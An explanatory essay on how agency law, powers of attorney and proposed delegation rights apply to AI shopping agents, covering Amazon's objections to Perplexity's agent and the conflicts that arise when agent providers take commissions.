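An agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action taken. An agent has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes the agent is authorized, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose Maria tells the clinic that her daughter handles her appointments, but privately tells her daughter never to cancel one. If the daughter cancels one anyway, she lacks actual authority but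 has apparent authority, because the clinic can rely on what Maria told it. Maria loses the slot and may have a claim against her daughter. A stranger who phones the clinic and says he acts for Maria has neither kind of authority, because his own word can't create it.

Software can't agree to act for anyone, own property or pay damages. The *Restatement* says that a computer program can't be a legal agent and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts without human review, but its official comments describe them as tools. The same idea makes companies responsible for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and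 ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

Treating agents as tools helped Perplexity, but it may hurt users. Jason Yeh's assistant, for example, ran up a $200 cancellation fee. If Yeh had told a human assistant only to look for dinner reservations, that assistant would have had no actual authority to book a table. Yeh would have had a good argument against the fee, unless he had given the restaurant some reason to think the assistant had authority. But if the assistant is a tool, the restaurant can say that Yeh made the booking himself, as though he had pressed the wrong button. Courts sometimes release people from contracts they made by mistake, but are less likely to do so when the other side had no reason to notice the error.

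Courts could soften this result without calling software a legal agent. They could ask what the user had permitted and what the restaurant could reasonably have known, much as they do for human assistants. Signed credentials would help answer both questions.

### What a power of attorney permits

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorizes another person, often called an attorney, to act for her. Many attorneys are relatives with no legal training. More than half of American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2006. The act covers money and property but excludes health care decisions, so Maria could use it to let her son pay the clinic but not choose her treatment.

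Even if Maria authorizes her son to do everything she could do herself, the act withholds some dangerous powers unless the document grants them expressly. They include the power to:

- make gifts of her property
- create, change or end a trust
- change who receives an asset, such as a life insurance payout, when she dies
- pass the attorney's authority on to someone else
- waive her right to a survivor's pension

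The act's optional form lists 13 ordinary subjects, such as banking and taxes, and a principal can grant authority over all of them by initialling one line. She has to initial each of the most dangerous powers separately, below a warning that granting them could significantly reduce her property. One of these powers is delegating to someone else, which matters for AI agents because they may pass work to helper agents without asking.

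The authority ends when the principal dies or revokes it, when its purpose is complete, or when the document says it ends. It also ends if the attorney dies, resigns or loses mental capacity and the document names no successor. If the attorney is the principal's spouse, filing for divorce normally ends it. Unless the document says otherwise, the authority doesn't end merely because time passes or the principal loses capacity. Many people sign a power of attorney to prepare for losing capacity, but the attorney may then keep the authority after the principal can no longer supervise or revoke it.

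Revocation doesn't affect people who act in good faith without knowing about it. Suppose Maria revokes her son's authority on Monday but doesn't tell the bank, which pays out $500 on his instructions on Wednesday. The payment binds Maria, who then has to recover the money from her son. The rule puts the risk on the principal because she chose the attorney and knows when she has revoked his authority. It would be harsher on principals if a court applied it to software. An AI agent could make hundreds of requests before a service learned of the revocation, and a service can check a token's status much more easily than a bank clerk can investigate a paper document.

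The act also addresses the opposite problem, in which a bank refuses a valid document. States can choose between two versions of the rule. The narrower one covers only powers of attorney on the official form. Under the broader one, a bank has seven business days to accept a notarised power of attorney or ask for more evidence, such as the attorney's sworn statement. Once it gets that evidence, it has five business days to accept. It can't insist on its own form. It may refuse if it knows of a revocation, believes in good faith that the attorney lacks authority, or has reported suspected abuse of the principal to the authorities. If it refuses wrongly, a court can order it to accept and make it pay the legal costs.

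An AI agent can't benefit from the rules that make others deal with an attorney, because an attorney must be a legal person. A company such as Perplexity could qualify in principle, but it would then have to act in good faith and within its authority. Unless the power of attorney said otherwise, it would also have to be loyal to the principal and keep records of the money it handled.

These duties don't prevent abuse. In 2009 a New York jury convicted Anthony Marshall, the son of the philanthropist Brooke Astor, who had Alzheimer's disease, of crimes that included using his power of attorney to give himself about $1 million in extra pay for managing her money. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of banks' reports of suspected exploitation, found an average loss of about $50,000 when the victim knew the suspect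 and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. The reports cover many kinds of theft, and some suspicions may have been wrong, so they don't show how often attorneys abuse their powers. But they fit the worry that a trusted person with access can take more. A bank that checks a dishonest attorney's document will find it valid, just as a clinic will accept a valid token from an agent that is misusing it.

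### The case for a right to delegate

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a person who is entitled to use an online service should normally be able to send an authorized agent. On their account, a representative claims no new right, because the principal is only using a right she already has through someone else. If Maria is allowed to move her appointment on the clinic's website, an agent that moves it for her gets nothing she couldn't have got herself.

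They would let websites restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available. Agents would have to disclose their purpose and who authorized them, and websites would have to disclose how they treat agents. In their view, users could gain a great deal, because agents could compare prices, dispute unfair charges and give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people can afford.

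The argument depends on what right the user already has. A gym member usually can't send a friend to use her membership, and a student can't send someone else to sit an exam. If a website's terms grant access only to the customer in person, it isn't obvious that she has a right she can exercise through somebody else, so the proposal would require the law to override some contracts. The law already does this when it makes a bank accept a power of attorney instead of insisting on its own form, but that rule protects people who may be unable to act for themselves, which is a stronger reason than convenience.

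Zhang and Xu (2026) give an economic reason in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The user must be able to revoke the right, and the agent must act openly as her representative and stay within her permissions. In their model, the user, the agent's provider and the website each invest before they bargain over the gains. Each party receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join.

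As an invented example, suppose the three can produce $90 of value together. If the website can veto agents, no smaller group can produce anything, so each gets $30. Now suppose the law protects the agent's access, and the user and provider can produce $60 without the website's cooperation. The website adds $30 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share therefore falls to $10, while the user and provider get $40 each. This gives them more reason to put time and money into the agent, but the website has less reason to invest in things such as fraud detection.

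Zhang and Xu identify another problem with an unconditional right. An agent's provider doesn't pay for all the harm the agent causes to the website or others, so it may spend too little on safety. They propose protecting only certified agents, which would have to meet standards for authorization, revocation, audit records, security, data use and the number of requests they make. A website could block an agent that failed to meet these standards, but it couldn't block a certified agent merely for being automated. This arrangement did better in their simulations, but Zhang and Xu chose the numbers for illustration, so the results don't predict what would happen at Amazon.

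Certification would also need a body that both websites and agent companies trust. A website that sells its own assistant has a reason to fail its rivals' agents, and a certifier may be too lenient if agent companies pay it.

### The website's interests

Amazon has several reasons to object to agents, and some could justify restrictions even if users had a right to delegate:

| Interest | Amazon's concern or claim | Possible restriction short of a ban |
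|---|---|---|
| Security | Agents may store customers' login details | Require limited tokens in place of passwords |
| Fraud | A disguised agent makes stolen accounts harder to spot | Require agents to identify themselves; confirm unusual orders with the customer |
| Advertising | Advertisers shouldn't pay for ads that only software loads | Require identification, then leave agents out of the count |
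| Control of property | Outsiders use servers that Amazon owns | Limit the number of requests or charge for heavy use |

Security is the most persuasive concern, because a company that stores many customers' passwords attracts thieves. Identification would help address the concerns about fraud and advertising, so Amazon was right to demand it.

EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that it has to filter out agent traffic before it charges advertisers. This filtering is a real cost. Amazon also loses the chance to influence the shopper with advertisements, but that is a poor reason for a ban. Customers have no duty to look at advertisements, and someone who sends a friend to the shops avoids them too. Lost advertising is a stronger reason for a free news site, which may have no other income from the visit.

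Owning the servers gives Amazon some control over who uses them, but American courts have often looked for harm as well. Pattison and colleagues describe two cases. In 2000 a court stopped a company from searching eBay's listings with software that produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003 California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its computers. An agent buying shoes for one customer puts almost no burden on Amazon's servers, but an agent that checks prices every minute for a million customers might burden them.

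Amazon compares AI agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some legal support because California has required delivery apps to get restaurants' agreement since 2021. But a delivery app offers the restaurant's food to the public, while Comet works in an account that Amazon already lets the customer use. A company that built its own storefront from Amazon's listings would be closer to the delivery app.

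### Whom the provider works for

Maria gains less from a right to send an agent if the agent's provider earns money from the choices the agent makes for her. Suppose a pharmacy pays the provider $3 for each prescription, and the agent sends hers there for $22 when another pharmacy charges $15. If Maria's daughter chose the pharmacy for her and secretly took the $3, the daughter would breach her duty of loyalty under agency law, and Maria could demand the money. A human agent may keep such a payment only if the principal consents after learning the important facts.

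An AI provider can argue that it owes no such duty because it only supplies a tool, and it may disclose its commissions in terms that few users read. But the *Restatement* says that contract labels don't decide whether an agency relationship exists. If a provider promises to choose and buy on a user's behalf and under her control, a court could decide that the company is her agent, even though its software can't be. Perplexity has presented its product both ways. In a public reply to Amazon in November 2025, it compared an AI assistant to an employee the user hires, and it then won its appeal because the judges saw the assistant as a tool. If a company seeks access because it represents the user, it should accept a representative's duties.

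The conflict already exists in commercial products. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed sale. OpenAI said the fee did not influence product results, but when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled its checkout. A quick checkout is convenient for the user, but this preference also favours merchants who pay OpenAI.

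Blocking outside agents wouldn't solve the problem, because customers would be left with Amazon's own shopping assistant, and Amazon profits from what they buy.

A strict duty of loyalty could end free agents funded by commissions, so people who can't afford a subscription might lose access. A milder rule would require providers to disclose any payment next to the choice it affects, and forbid payments from influencing choices about medicine or large sums of money. The certification standards that Zhang and Xu list cover security and accountability but not loyalty, so a certified agent could still send Maria to the $22 pharmacy.
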